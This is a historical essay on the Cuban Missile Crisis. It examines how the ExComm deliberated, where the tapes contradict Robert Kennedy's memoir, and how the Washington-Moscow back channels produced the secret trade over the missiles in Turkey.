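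President Kennedy compared his advisers with the congressional leaders he had briefed on Monday 22 October, shortly before his speech. Several of the leaders wanted stronger action, but he believed they would probably have reached his conclusion if they had spent five days going through the alternatives. Robert Kennedy names two of them in *Thirteen Days: A Memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Senator Richard Russell said he could not live with himself if he did not urge greater force, and Senator William Fulbright called for military action. Fulbright's position is more telling because he had opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before, so he can't be dismissed as a habitual hawk.

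The comparison is suggestive but not a controlled test. The senators had one tense meeting with a president who had already decided, and they were not responsible for what followed. They also met him on the seventh day, when a strike force was nearly ready.

On 17 October Kennedy sent McCone to Gettysburg to brief former President Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy Solicits Dwight D. Eisenhower's Advice* reports that Eisenhower thought negotiation would only give the Soviets time to finish the sites, and that he saw an air strike as the only workable option. So Kennedy, most of his advisers, Eisenhower and several congressional leaders favored force soon after hearing the news.

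Extra time did not affect everyone this way. The Joint Chiefs still wanted to bomb at the end of the week, and Acheson did not change his mind either. Bohlen, by contrast, was urging diplomacy by the third day. The extra days mattered because they swayed the undecided, most importantly the president.

Robert Kennedy made a stronger version of the claim. He wrote that if the group had been forced to decide in 24 hours, or had debated in public, it would have taken a quite different course with far greater risks. He called the time to argue, disagree and argue again essential. However, his memoir is unreliable on several other points.

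### What the tapes did to *Thirteen Days*

For years after its publication in 1969, *Thirteen Days* was the best-known inside account of the meetings. The public learned only in 1973 that President Kennedy had taped them, when the Watergate investigation revealed Nixon's recordings and people asked whether earlier presidents had made them too. Stern, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis 45 Years Later*, says there are more than 22 hours of ExComm recordings. Stern was the Kennedy Library's historian and in 1981 became the first person outside the group to hear them. The library released them between 1983 and 1997.

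Stern concluded that Robert Kennedy's memoir was largely fictional. In it, Kennedy presents himself as an early supporter of the blockade, moved by the thought of a large country attacking a small one without warning. On the tape of the first day, he warns that bombing would "kill an awful lot of people". His biographer, Arthur Schlesinger, quoted this as proof that Kennedy had opposed force from the start. Stern shows from the context that Kennedy was arguing that bombing was inadequate and that the United States should invade.

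Other claims in the memoir are also wrong. Rusk attended 19 of the 20 recorded meetings, though the memoir says that he was frequently absent and that the group had no chairman. Stern rejects as completely untrue its claim that the group spent more time in the first five days on the morality of a surprise attack than on anything else. President Kennedy had discussed removing the American missiles from Turkey but had never given the order, although the memoir says he had done so some time before the crisis.

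Stern sometimes overcorrects Robert Kennedy's memoir. He disputes its statement that McNamara had become the blockade's strongest advocate by Wednesday, and quotes McNamara calling for a full invasion. But in the minutes of 20 October, McNamara presents the "blockade route" at length and opposes an ultimatum as too risky. In the same minutes, Robert Kennedy says this is the last chance to destroy Castro, which Stern quotes, but he also proposes starting with a blockade and bombing only if the Soviets keep building. He seems to have been a hawk who accepted a cautious first step, which is less flattering than his memoir but less extreme than Stern's portrait.

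The claim about time does not depend on the memoir. On the first day's tape, President Kennedy was planning at least to bomb the missiles. On Thursday night, before anyone knew how the crisis would end, he dictated a record for himself that opinion had switched. His December interview came six years before his brother's book appeared. This evidence shows that an air strike was his leading option on Tuesday and that he had abandoned it by Thursday night. It does not prove that he would have bombed on Wednesday if forced to choose, since an immediate deadline might have made him more cautious.

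Whether the change was an improvement depends on what would have followed an air strike. Nobody can know, but later evidence makes a strike look riskier than it did at the time. The warheads were already in Cuba, and the Soviet force there was several times larger than US officials believed.

### Had Kennedy already made up his mind?

Cohn argues instead that Kennedy used the ExComm meetings mainly to build support for a blockade he had chosen elsewhere.

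Part of her evidence comes from before the crisis. On 1 October McNamara and the Joint Chiefs heard a briefing on possible missiles in Cuba and decided to alert the commander of the Atlantic Fleet to prepare for a blockade. Two days later the fleet began to reorganize, using a scheduled amphibious exercise as cover. Cohn suggests that Kennedy may therefore have favored a blockade before his advisers first met. This seems doubtful, because he told them on 16 October that he would at least take out the missiles. The Navy's preparations made a blockade easier to choose but don't show that Kennedy had already decided on one.

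Her case is stronger from Thursday onward. Sorensen wrote that by 18 October Kennedy had moved from the air strike to the blockade. On Friday morning, after an unpleasant meeting with the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy asked Sorensen and Robert Kennedy to pull the group together quickly. When another aide, Kenneth O'Donnell, asked what would happen without a consensus, Kennedy replied that he would make his own decision anyway. Sorensen then drafted a speech announcing a blockade while the others were still debating, and he never wrote one announcing an attack.

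Kennedy took some care with the advisers he had overruled. After the decision on 20 October he said that "the ones whose plans we're not taking are the lucky ones". The next morning his advisers brought written recommendations, which Robert Kennedy had requested, but the president declined to collect them. On the 22nd he told them all to "sing one song". That afternoon, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), he said that a message from the British prime minister made the best argument for doing nothing, and that he now needed strong arguments for what he was doing.

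From Tuesday to Thursday Kennedy was changing his mind, and from Friday to Monday he was mostly getting others to accept his decision and working out how to carry it out. Those later days were also useful. Robert Kennedy describes how the group split in two, with one half writing the case for a blockade and the other the case for an attack. The two halves exchanged papers, criticized them and returned them for answers. The blockade team had to supply a legal basis, a procedure for stopping ships and a plan for the Organization of American States, whose unanimous vote on 23 October gave the quarantine legal support. Sorensen, who had been impatient with the delay, later said it had let everyone think the blockade through more thoroughly.

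### How good was the deliberation?

The psychologist Irving Janis used the ExComm as his model of a group that thinks well. He popularized the term "groupthink" for what happens when a close-knit group values agreement so highly that its members stop examining its plans critically. His main example was the Bay of Pigs, where Kennedy's advisers approved a bad plan almost unanimously. Janis argued that Kennedy did much better in 1962 with many of the same people. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak freely, brought in outsiders, and let advisers comment beyond their own departments.

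Janis relied on memoirs and interviews, so his account shares some of their flaws. Participants may have felt less free than he supposed. One, quoted by Cohn, recalled that the whole group knew "little brother was watching" and noting each person's position.

In 1983, the political scientist Paul Anderson studied detailed notes of four ExComm meetings. He found that the group made a series of yes-or-no choices rather than following the textbook procedure of listing goals, comparing every option and choosing the best. Someone proposed an action, others raised objections, and the group accepted it or moved on to something else. Anderson called this decision-making by objection. It suits situations where avoiding disaster matters more than finding the ideal policy, but the group never considers an option that nobody seriously proposes.

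Steyer and Laroche (2013), in their *Book review* of *Talk at the Brink*, describe how the sociologist David Gibson analyzed the ExComm recordings. He focused on three decisions: how to respond to the missiles, which ships to stop, and how to answer Khrushchev's two offers. This reduced more than twenty hours of tape to about five, which he retranscribed using the methods of conversation analysis, the study of how people take turns, interrupt, hesitate and change the subject. He treated the discussion as a kind of storytelling about the future. Each option was the beginning of a story, and the group kept retelling the stories to see whether any ended well.

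At first, no option seemed acceptable. A strike might bring Soviet retaliation. A blockade would leave the missiles in place, and if it failed, Kennedy might have to attack them after they were ready to fire. Gibson (2011), in *Avoiding catastrophe*, argues that the blockade became acceptable because the ExComm stopped fully discussing the risk of that later attack. Members left the risk out, described it vaguely, interrupted one another or failed to take it up when someone mentioned it. Gibson calls this suppression, but he does not mean that anyone planned it.

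If Gibson is right, the extra days helped by giving the group time to set aside the worst objection to a choice that turned out well. But the recordings leave out two of the most important meetings, those of Thursday night and Saturday afternoon, and the minutes of the Saturday meeting show that several people raised that objection. Rusk asked whether the United States dared to attack operational missile sites. Dillon said that starting with a blockade would carry a great danger of a launch, and McCone warned against a long delay for the same reason. Kennedy therefore heard the objection before he decided, even if the group avoided it in the recorded meetings.

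Gibson's second case is harder to explain away. Once the blockade began, the group struggled to say how stopping ships would remove missiles already in Cuba, so it could not agree on which ships to stop. While members talked, ships reached the blockade line, and the group let them through by default. Gibson calls this decision-making by indecision, though historians had often described it as deliberate restraint.

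Bernstein is harsher about the quality of the talk, calling it sometimes spastic and frequently desultory. The ExComm never systematically discussed why Khrushchev had sent the missiles. On 17 October Ball argued that the Soviet leader had misjudged the consequences, while most of the others thought he wanted leverage over Berlin. According to Bernstein, nobody suggested that he might be protecting Cuba from an American attack, although the CIA had been sponsoring raids on the island for the past year. That omission made a private approach to Khrushchev look less promising than it was. The six days improved the choice between bombing and blockading, but nobody reconsidered talking to Khrushchev first.

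Acheson, who attended some of the early sessions, thought them "repetitive, leaderless, and a waste of time". The tapes confirm that they were repetitive. But repetition may be how a group changes its mind, since people who reject an idea at first sometimes need to hear it several more times before they can accept it.

### Does a better process bring better results?

In 1987, Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth studied 19 international crises involving the United States since the Second World War to see whether the quality of decision-making was related to the outcome. They scored each crisis for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, such as failing to consider alternatives or ignoring the risks of the preferred one, and outside experts rated the outcomes. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict, and both correlations were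 about 0.6. The missile crisis scored as one of the best-handled.

David Welch, a political scientist, objected in 1989 that newer evidence did not support that score. He argued that the ExComm showed many of the faults on the list and the crisis still ended well, which weakens the link between process and outcome. Herek, Janis and Huth replied that he had misjudged the evidence. Such assessments are difficult in general because people who know how a crisis ended may see good judgment in the successes and bad judgment in the failures. An easier problem also allows both calm, careful discussion and a good result, so a correlation across 19 cases cannot show whether the discussion improved the result.

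Ole Holsti's *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) examines the effects of time pressure more directly, by comparing the missile crisis with the summer of 1914. He coded the diplomatic documents of the European powers and found that as stress rose, leaders wrote more often about the shortage of time. They also came to believe that they were running out of options while their enemies still had a choice. In 1962, leaders in Washington and Moscow were more willing to slow events down and to leave the other side a way out. Kennedy had recently read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, a history of how the First World War began, and according to his brother he talked about it during the crisis.

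Comparing the Cuban crisis with 1914 cannot show that time made the difference, because the two cases differ in so many other ways. The length of the 1914 crisis even counts against the simple view that more time leads to a better outcome. It lasted more than five weeks from the assassination in Sarajevo to the general war, while the Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days. A long crisis helps little if the people who must decide learn what they are deciding only at the end. In 1914, most of the early weeks passed before the other powers knew what Austria-Hungary would demand, and then ultimatums and mobilization plans forced decisions within days or hours.

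### 27 October, when there were only hours

On Saturday 27 October Kennedy's government faced several urgent decisions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *“Black Saturday” Threatens a Calamity*, at 9 a.m. Radio Moscow began broadcasting Khrushchev's second message, which included a demand about the missiles in Turkey. The ExComm held the first of that day's three meetings at 10 a.m. Later it learned that Major Anderson's U-2 had been lost over Cuba.

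On 23 October, the ExComm had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a U-2, American aircraft would destroy an SA-2 site once Kennedy gave specific permission. McNamara had said the attack could take place within two hours of news of the shootdown.

According to Robert Kennedy, almost everyone now agreed that bombers should attack the antiaircraft sites early the next morning. The president held back the attack because he wanted proof that the plane had not simply crashed, and a review of what might follow. He said he was less worried about the first step than about both sides climbing to "the fourth and fifth step".

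The memoir is not enough on its own here either, but other sources give it some support. The official minutes of 23 October also record a plan for retaliation. In a note to the president on the evening of the 27th, which Stern quotes, Robert Kennedy wrote that there was no sense in attacking only the antiaircraft weapons and that "if we go in we go in hard". At that evening's meeting McNamara recommended calling up air reserve squadrons and ships to carry troops for an invasion. The president agreed to the squadrons but asked to wait on the ships because he was trying to get a settlement, and no reprisal took place.

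Holding back mattered more than anyone in the room knew, because Soviet officers in Cuba had ordered the attack without a decision from Khrushchev. The advisers took it as a sign that Moscow was ready to fight, and a reprisal would have killed Soviet crews. The advance plan made it possible to bomb quickly, but Kennedy had to approve the bombing first, which gave him a chance to stop it.

Kennedy also disagreed with most of his advisers about trading away the missiles in Turkey. They feared that giving up the missiles under threat would shake the confidence of America's NATO allies. Kennedy thought reasonable people would see the trade as fair, and he did not want a war over missiles that were already obsolete. Stern says he resisted nearly unanimous pressure to refuse the trade.

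The group never settled the question openly. Most members wanted to answer Khrushchev's first letter and ignore the second. In Gibson's analysis, as Steyer and Laroche summarize it, the two views coexisted because members avoided challenging the president directly. Kennedy's public answer to the first letter and his secret assurance about Turkey gave him the advantages of both positions.

The decision was largely Kennedy's own. If the ExComm had decided by majority that afternoon, it would probably have rejected the trade and might well have approved the bombing. But Kennedy had considered such a trade before. On 20 October McNamara told him that the United States would have to offer something in return for the missiles in Cuba, perhaps its own missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kennedy agreed that at an appropriate time he would have to say he was willing to do this. A week later he could decide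 within hours partly because he had already worked out what he could give up.

### What nobody decided

The ExComm did not learn of some of the greatest dangers of the crisis in time to act on them. On the same Saturday, a U-2 pilot, Major Charles Maultsby, was collecting air samples near the North Pole when the northern lights confused his navigation. He flew more than 300 miles (480 kilometers) into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and two American F-102s took off to protect him. Because of the heightened alert, the F-102s carried nuclear missiles instead of their usual conventional ones, so their pilots had only nuclear weapons to fight with. Maultsby was flying too high for the Soviet fighters to reach and left Soviet airspace before Kennedy had finished reacting to the news.

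Bernstein lists other incidents. The Air Force test-launched an intercontinental missile from California during the crisis, which Soviet agents could have mistaken for the start of an attack. A Soviet submarine captain apparently came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled these events, and the ExComm spent little time on the risk of such mistakes. McNamara later concluded that leaders cannot manage a crisis like this and must avoid getting into one.

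Kennedy was also lucky with the quarantine. He said in December that it had more power than he and his advisers had first expected, because the Soviets did not want American sailors searching ships that carried secret equipment. This helped his policy succeed, but he had not chosen it for that reason.

These incidents changed the risks of taking extra time. During the first week, Khrushchev did not know that Washington had found the missiles, and a day of private debate reduced Kennedy's military advantage somewhat and created another chance of a leak. After Kennedy's speech, bombers were flying with nuclear weapons, the Navy was hunting Soviet submarines, and tired officers on both sides were making decisions far from their leaders. Each further day gave Kennedy and Khrushchev more time to reach an agreement, but it also allowed another flight like Maultsby's. In his letter of 28 October,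 Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether Soviet forces could easily have mistaken Maultsby's plane for a nuclear bomber.

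## How did Washington and Moscow communicate, and what did the back channels settle?

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no direct line to each other in October 1962. They exchanged letters, made public statements, passed messages through the United Nations, and used back channels (unofficial or secret contacts between governments). An important letter could take half a day to arrive, and one message that greatly encouraged Washington came from a man Moscow had not asked to send it. Robert Kennedy's secret promise to the Soviet ambassador became part of the settlement, and American officials denied it for about 26 years.

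### Letters, broadcasts and the United Nations

Letters had the most authority because they came from the leaders themselves, but embassies had to translate and telegraph them. Khrushchev told Kennedy in his letter of 26 October that further exchanges at such a distance, even in secret, would hardly add anything (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962).

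Radio broadcasts reached the other capital at once, but they were public. After Khrushchev broadcast his demand about the missiles in Turkey on 27 October, Kennedy could not openly agree to it without seeming to give up an ally's weapons under threat.

U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, passed messages between the two governments and proposed that the Soviet Union stop sending arms to Cuba during talks while the United States left Soviet ships alone. The Soviet delegate Valerian Zorin reports in his *Telegram from Soviet delegate to the UN Zorin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962) that he delivered Khrushchev's reply at 1 p.m. on 26 October, and that U Thant showed him Kennedy's reply after getting permission from the Americans. The next morning a Soviet ship was a hundred miles from the quarantine line, and Kennedy learned that nobody had told Moscow exactly where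 the line was. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he asked U Thant to tell the Soviet officials in New York. U Thant was useful for such practical matters because both governments would talk to him, but he could not commit either of them to anything.

### The offer that Moscow did not make

On Friday 26 October, Aleksandr Feklisov urgently invited John Scali, the diplomatic correspondent of ABC News, to lunch. Feklisov worked at the Soviet embassy under the name Fomin and ran the KGB's Washington station. The two men had been meeting for over a year, and Scali had told the FBI about the meetings from the start.

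In Scali's account, Feklisov proposed a settlement in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its missile bases under UN supervision, Castro would promise never to accept such weapons again, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Scali took this to the State Department, where Rusk considered it the first concrete Soviet offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *John Scali Has Lunch With a Soviet Spy* reports that Rusk told Scali to reply that the highest officials in the government saw possibilities in the idea. Scali met Feklisov again in a hotel coffee shop at about 7:30 that evening.

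The historians Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found a different version in Feklisov's cables to Moscow. In the cables, Scali is the frightened one, warning that the United States will bomb and invade Cuba within 48 hours. He then wonders aloud why Castro could not offer to remove the missiles in return for a guarantee against attack. Feklisov did not treat this as an American offer or report it that afternoon. After the second meeting he thought he had an American proposal, but he waited until about midnight to cable Moscow.

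Feklisov's cable arrived at 2:20 p.m. Moscow time on Saturday, nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his first letter. KGB staff spent an hour deciphering and summarizing it, and it sat in the chairman's office for four more hours before he sent it to the foreign minister. By then Khrushchev had sent his second letter. On Saturday Scali met Feklisov again to complain about the demand over Turkey, and the report of that meeting reached the Foreign Ministry only after Khrushchev had publicly accepted Kennedy's terms.

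The Scali-Feklisov channel carried an American message to the KGB, but the message did not reach Khrushchev in time to affect his letters. The two men gave different accounts of how Scali responded when Feklisov suggested that American forces should also leave the southern United States. According to the KGB's summary, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet Intelligence Report on Meeting with Scali and American Proposal* (1962), Feklisov reported that Scali said Kennedy could secretly promise this, but Scali told the State Department that he had avoided the subject.

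Fursenko and Naftali think the two men, both afraid of war, may have seized on a formula that U Thant had been suggesting since 24 October. They doubt anyone will ever establish who proposed it first. The formula had its effect in Washington, where Kennedy believed Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev and so read Khrushchev's rather vague first letter as a firm offer. The misunderstanding happened to help, but an angrier conversation over lunch could have misled Kennedy just as badly in the other direction.

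### Why private assurances had lost their value

Before the crisis, Robert Kennedy's main private contact was Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked in Washington as a journalist. In June 1962 Bolshakov brought him an appeal from Khrushchev about the roughly 5,000 American troops President Kennedy had sent to Thailand the month before. The president promised orally to withdraw troops and did so. That autumn Bolshakov also passed on an assurance that the Soviet weapons going to Cuba were purely defensive. The photographs taken on 14 October showed this was false, and the Kennedys could no longer rely on his messages.

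Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, had the same problem. Robert Kennedy visited him at the embassy on the evening of 23 October and described the meeting in *Memorandum From Attorney General Kennedy to President Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy reminded Dobrynin that about six weeks earlier the ambassador had denied that there were long-range missiles in Cuba or any plans to send them. Dobrynin confirmed that he had said so. Moscow had not told him about the missiles, so he had unknowingly given false information.

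Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that he had come on his own, not on the president's instructions. But in the memorandum he told the president that he had made his points "as you suggested". Such a visit let the president speak plainly without committing himself, but Dobrynin had to guess how much authority his visitor had.

The channel could still work because the Americans did not have to take the Soviet promise on trust. Reconnaissance aircraft could photograph the missile sites, and the pictures would show whether crews were taking them apart. Khrushchev had to rely more on Kennedy's word, because the American missiles in Turkey would stay there for months after his own had left Cuba. When Robert Kennedy later asked the Soviets to accept an oral promise about the missiles in Turkey, he reminded Dobrynin that the president had kept his oral promise about Thailand.

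### From Friday morning to Sunday afternoon

The main messages of the last three days went in this order, all in Washington time.

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| Friday, 9:43 a.m. | A messenger brings Khrushchev's first letter to the American embassy in Moscow |
| Friday, 1:30 p.m. | Scali and Feklisov have lunch |
| Friday, about 7:30 p.m. | Scali gives Feklisov the American answer |
| Friday, 9:15 p.m. | The State Department passes Khrushchev's letter to the White House |
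| Saturday, 9 a.m. | Radio Moscow begins broadcasting Khrushchev's second message |
| Saturday, 7:45 p.m. | Robert Kennedy meets Dobrynin |
| Saturday, 8:05 p.m. | The State Department telegraphs Kennedy's reply to the first letter |
| Sunday morning | Radio Moscow broadcasts Khrushchev's acceptance |
| Sunday, 4:35 p.m. | The White House releases Kennedy's answer |

Khrushchev's first letter took about eleven and a half hours to get from the embassy in Moscow to the White House. The times on the embassy's telegram, reproduced in *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), suggest that most of the delay came in transmission and handling after the letter was translated. The embassy dated its translation 7 p.m. Moscow time, just over two hours after the letter arrived.

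Because of the delay, Kennedy lost a chance to answer before Khrushchev raised his demands. On Friday morning he told the ExComm that the missiles would leave only if the United States invaded or traded something for them, and by then the letter was probably already at the embassy. He received it less than twelve hours before the second message, and most of that time was overnight. If it had arrived within an hour, he would have had nearly a full day to reply. Nobody knows whether a quick reply would have stopped Khrushchev from asking for more.

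The wording of the first letter was also unclear. Khrushchev offered to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba would carry no arms. He wrote that if Kennedy promised not to invade, the need for Soviet military specialists in Cuba would disappear. Fursenko and Naftali say the letter, taken by itself, committed him only to peaceful cargoes in the future. That reading is a little strict, since he also wrote that without a threat of attack "the question of armaments would disappear". But he never plainly said he would remove the missiles.

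Khrushchev did say so in the second message, the *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962*, but now he wanted the American missiles out of Turkey in return. He proposed that both governments make their promises at the United Nations and carry them out within two or three weeks, or a month at most. The CIA suspected that his colleagues had pressed him to take a harder line. But Mikoyan later told the Cubans that Soviet leaders had not thought about Turkey until the American columnist Walter Lippmann suggested a trade in a newspaper on 25 October, around the time Washington was treating another journalist's lunch conversation as a Soviet offer. Mikoyan had reason to play down the idea of a trade in front of the Cubans, who disliked it.

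According to History News Network, Robert Kennedy later took credit for the idea of answering the first letter and leaving the second aside, though Rusk thought Thompson had suggested it first. In the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter of October 26* (1962), the president described the first letter as if Khrushchev had clearly offered to remove the weapons under UN supervision, and called the terms generally acceptable. He did not mention Turkey, but he said that a settlement over Cuba would allow work on the "other armaments" raised in the second letter, and that he would discuss with his allies any useful proposals affecting NATO. The White House gave the text to the Soviet embassy and the press, so Moscow could read it without waiting for a diplomatic telegram.

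On Sunday Khrushchev announced his acceptance on the radio. His foreign ministry also sent Dobrynin instructions to give Robert Kennedy the answer in person, but they arrived an hour and a half after the broadcast because of a delay at the telegraph station. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR MFA* (1962) reports that Robert Kennedy called the answer a great relief and said he would finally be able to see his children.

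President Kennedy said at the start of his reply, the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), that he was answering Khrushchev's broadcast because the official text had not yet reached him. Both leaders had begun to use radio as their fastest way to reach each other, and they had no better alternative until their governments set up the hotline in 1963.

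### Two records of one meeting

On Saturday evening, after the full ExComm adjourned, nine men met in the president's office. Rusk proposed that Robert Kennedy tell Dobrynin privately that the missiles would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. The others agreed, and they all decided to tell nobody outside the room.

Dobrynin reported the conversation the same night in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Robert Kennedy's record, the *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), is dated three days later. The two accounts differ on several points.

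| Subject | Dobrynin, 27 October | Robert Kennedy, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in Turkey | The president sees no insurmountable difficulty, but needs four to five months and complete secrecy | No deal is possible and NATO must decide; a sentence saying he mentioned "four or five months" is crossed out by hand |
| Answer by Sunday | A request, not an ultimatum | A commitment is necessary by the next day; this is a statement of fact, not an ultimatum |
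| Use of force | The United States might bomb the bases in an extreme case, and the Soviets would surely respond in Europe | If the Soviets do not remove the bases, the Americans will |
| Promise not to invade | The United States is ready to give it as part of the settlement | It also depends on Cuba ending subversion in Latin America |

Dobrynin's version is much more believable on Turkey, because he wrote within hours for superiors who needed to know exactly what the Americans had offered. Robert Kennedy wrote after the danger had passed, when he was trying to keep the promise out of the files. The crossed-out sentence also matches the Soviet timetable. At a 1989 conference in Moscow, Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary was "very explicit that this was part of the deal", and that he himself had removed the passage while editing *Thirteen Days*.

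It is harder to know how strongly Robert Kennedy threatened force. He had reason to sound tough in a memorandum for American files. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy was very upset and kept saying that time was short. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whose comments the National Security Archive reprints, point out that he made the American threat less credible by admitting that the Soviets would probably retaliate in Europe. They conclude that he was asking for help in avoiding a war neither side wanted. The two records are compatible if he both warned that an attack was close and explained how much the president wanted to avoid it.

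Khrushchev's memoirs give a more dramatic version, in which Robert Kennedy said that the American military might overthrow the president. Dobrynin had reported only that some generals were "itching for a fight" and that events might get out of control. Rusk thought Khrushchev had either misunderstood the remark or misused it.

Dobrynin's account of his conversation with Robert Kennedy describes a trade. According to Dobrynin, Kennedy did not object in private to linking the missiles in Turkey to those in Cuba, and said that the president could settle the Turkish question if it was the only remaining obstacle. Bundy and Rusk long maintained that the president had simply informed Moscow of something he already meant to do. He did want the missiles out of Turkey, but their version is misleading because it omits the terms of the offer.

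### A public promise and a private one

Under the public deal, the Soviet Union would remove its weapons from Cuba, and Kennedy would end the quarantine and give assurances against an invasion, provided UN arrangements were satisfactory. Under a secret term, the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within four or five months.

Khrushchev tried to get the secret term in writing. In a private *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), dated 28 October, he repeated Robert Kennedy's offer and said that his public acceptance had taken it into account. The letter shows that he understood the promise as part of the bargain, but he wrote it to make the promise harder to break, so it does not prove that he would have rejected a deal without the promise.

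Dobrynin delivered the letter on Monday evening, and on Tuesday afternoon Robert Kennedy gave it back. Their accounts of that fifteen-minute meeting contradict each other. In his *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), Robert Kennedy wrote that he had again ruled out any deal and that Dobrynin had agreed there was none. In Dobrynin's *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962), Robert Kennedy confirmed the "understanding" more than once but refused to put it in writing. He explained that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". Dobrynin took the letter back because he thought that insisting would only weaken the promise.

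The private promise to remove the missiles from Turkey turned out to be clearer than the assurances against invading Cuba. Negotiators in New York worked until January 1963 without agreeing on a text for those assurances. In a memorandum published by the State Department, an American official later described that understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". The Air Force dismantled the missiles in Turkey a little later than Robert Kennedy had said, and its leaders did not know about the agreement they were carrying out, according to the National Security Archive.

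### Settling the crisis without Castro

Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms without asking Castro, who learned of the agreement from the news. In his first letter Khrushchev had said he was not speaking for Castro, and in his second that inspectors would need Cuba's permission. But on Sunday he agreed to UN supervision without it, and Castro then refused to let the inspectors in.

Kennedy had tried to reach Castro separately, authorizing a secret message through the Brazilian government on 26 October (Kornbluh 2022, *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson*). But Castro had no part in the exchanges that ended the crisis.

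Mikoyan went to Havana and spent much of November explaining the settlement to Castro. Garthoff, introducing the Soviet records of these talks, notes that Castro found the idea of trading the missiles in Cuba for those in Turkey repugnant. Mikoyan did not tell him that Moscow had secretly made such a trade. Khrushchev thought an American attack was close, and leaving Castro out made a quick agreement possible, because Castro would probably have objected. But it also meant Khrushchev had promised inspections he could not deliver.

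Turkey did not take part in the decision either, although the missiles were on its territory. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) reports that the Turkish military later needed special incentives to give them up.

### How the secret lasted, and what people learned from the false version

On the day Khrushchev accepted, Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents. He told Eisenhower that the United States could not get into a deal over Turkey and told Truman that it had rejected such a deal. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes these calls and the campaign that followed. In December the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, two journalists close to the president, who praised American firmness and quoted an unnamed official as saying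 that Adlai Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Stevenson had argued for negotiating over American bases, including those in Turkey. Kennedy had secretly made a deal over Turkey, and he had edited a draft of the article himself.

The secret lasted because few people knew it and they all had reasons to keep it. Robert Kennedy wanted a political career, and his colleagues wanted to protect NATO and the president's reputation. Dobrynin remained ambassador in Washington until 1986 and could not publish his version. Khrushchev said in memoirs published in 1974 that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles in exchange, but American officials kept denying it. Bernstein found evidence of a "hedged promise" in declassified papers before those officials admitted more. Bundy described the private assurance in a book in 1988,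 Sorensen confessed the next year, and the Russian government released Dobrynin's cable after the Soviet Union collapsed.

By then the public version had shaped a generation's understanding of crises. Nathan argues that the apparent victory convinced American strategists that they could use force in small, controlled amounts to get diplomatic results. He quotes McNamara saying afterward that there was no longer any such thing as strategy, "only crisis management". Kornbluh adds that Graham Allison relied on these incomplete accounts to build the models in *Essence of Decision*, one of the most influential books on how governments decide. In Kornbluh's view, the false story encouraged later leaders to rely on force and neglect negotiation.

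Bernstein asks whether Lyndon Johnson, who never learned of the trade, would have negotiated more flexibly over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy had compromised. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy were all in the room when Kennedy approved the secret assurance, and all three later helped Johnson escalate the war. Knowing about the trade did not make them noticeably more cautious, but it might have affected Johnson, who measured himself against Kennedy.

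### Was the secrecy justified?

The case for secrecy on the night of 27 October is strong. NATO had formally approved the missiles in Turkey, so a public trade would have required consulting the allies, and Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin he wanted an answer the next day. A private promise let the president make the concession immediately and deal with the allies afterward. The promise was also useful to Khrushchev, because he could tell his colleagues in the Soviet leadership about it, even though he could not tell the public.

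There are also serious objections to the secret deal. Kennedy traded away weapons based in an allied country without asking its government. Khrushchev had to look as if he had simply retreated, and he had no document to use if Kennedy changed his mind. American voters, and even the vice president, judged the outcome without knowing what Kennedy had conceded.

These objections grew stronger as the need for secrecy faded. Keeping the promise private helped prevent a war that weekend and protected the agreement until the missiles had left Turkey in April 1963. After that, secrecy mainly protected reputations. Kennedy could have kept the secret without helping to disgrace Stevenson, who had recommended the compromise.

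### What has to exist before the crisis

The contrast between Feklisov and Dobrynin suggests that a back channel needs reliable access to leaders in advance, as well as two people who know each other. Scali and Feklisov were already acquainted, as were Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, but only Kennedy and Dobrynin could reliably reach the people in charge. Rusk authorized Scali's second conversation, but Feklisov had no instructions, and his report waited for hours on someone else's desk. Robert Kennedy came from a meeting with the president, and officials in Moscow knew he was the president's brother.

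It also helped that Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin already knew each other. They had argued often, sometimes shouting, so Dobrynin could tell Moscow that he had never seen Kennedy so upset. An ambassador meeting Kennedy for the first time could have relayed the same words but would not have known that he was behaving unusually.

A faster connection does not by itself create a working relationship. Robert Kennedy gave Dobrynin a direct telephone number for the White House, but he could not have built such a relationship that evening. A channel between the United States and China for AI incidents would have the same limitation if the people at each end had never spoken before the first emergency.

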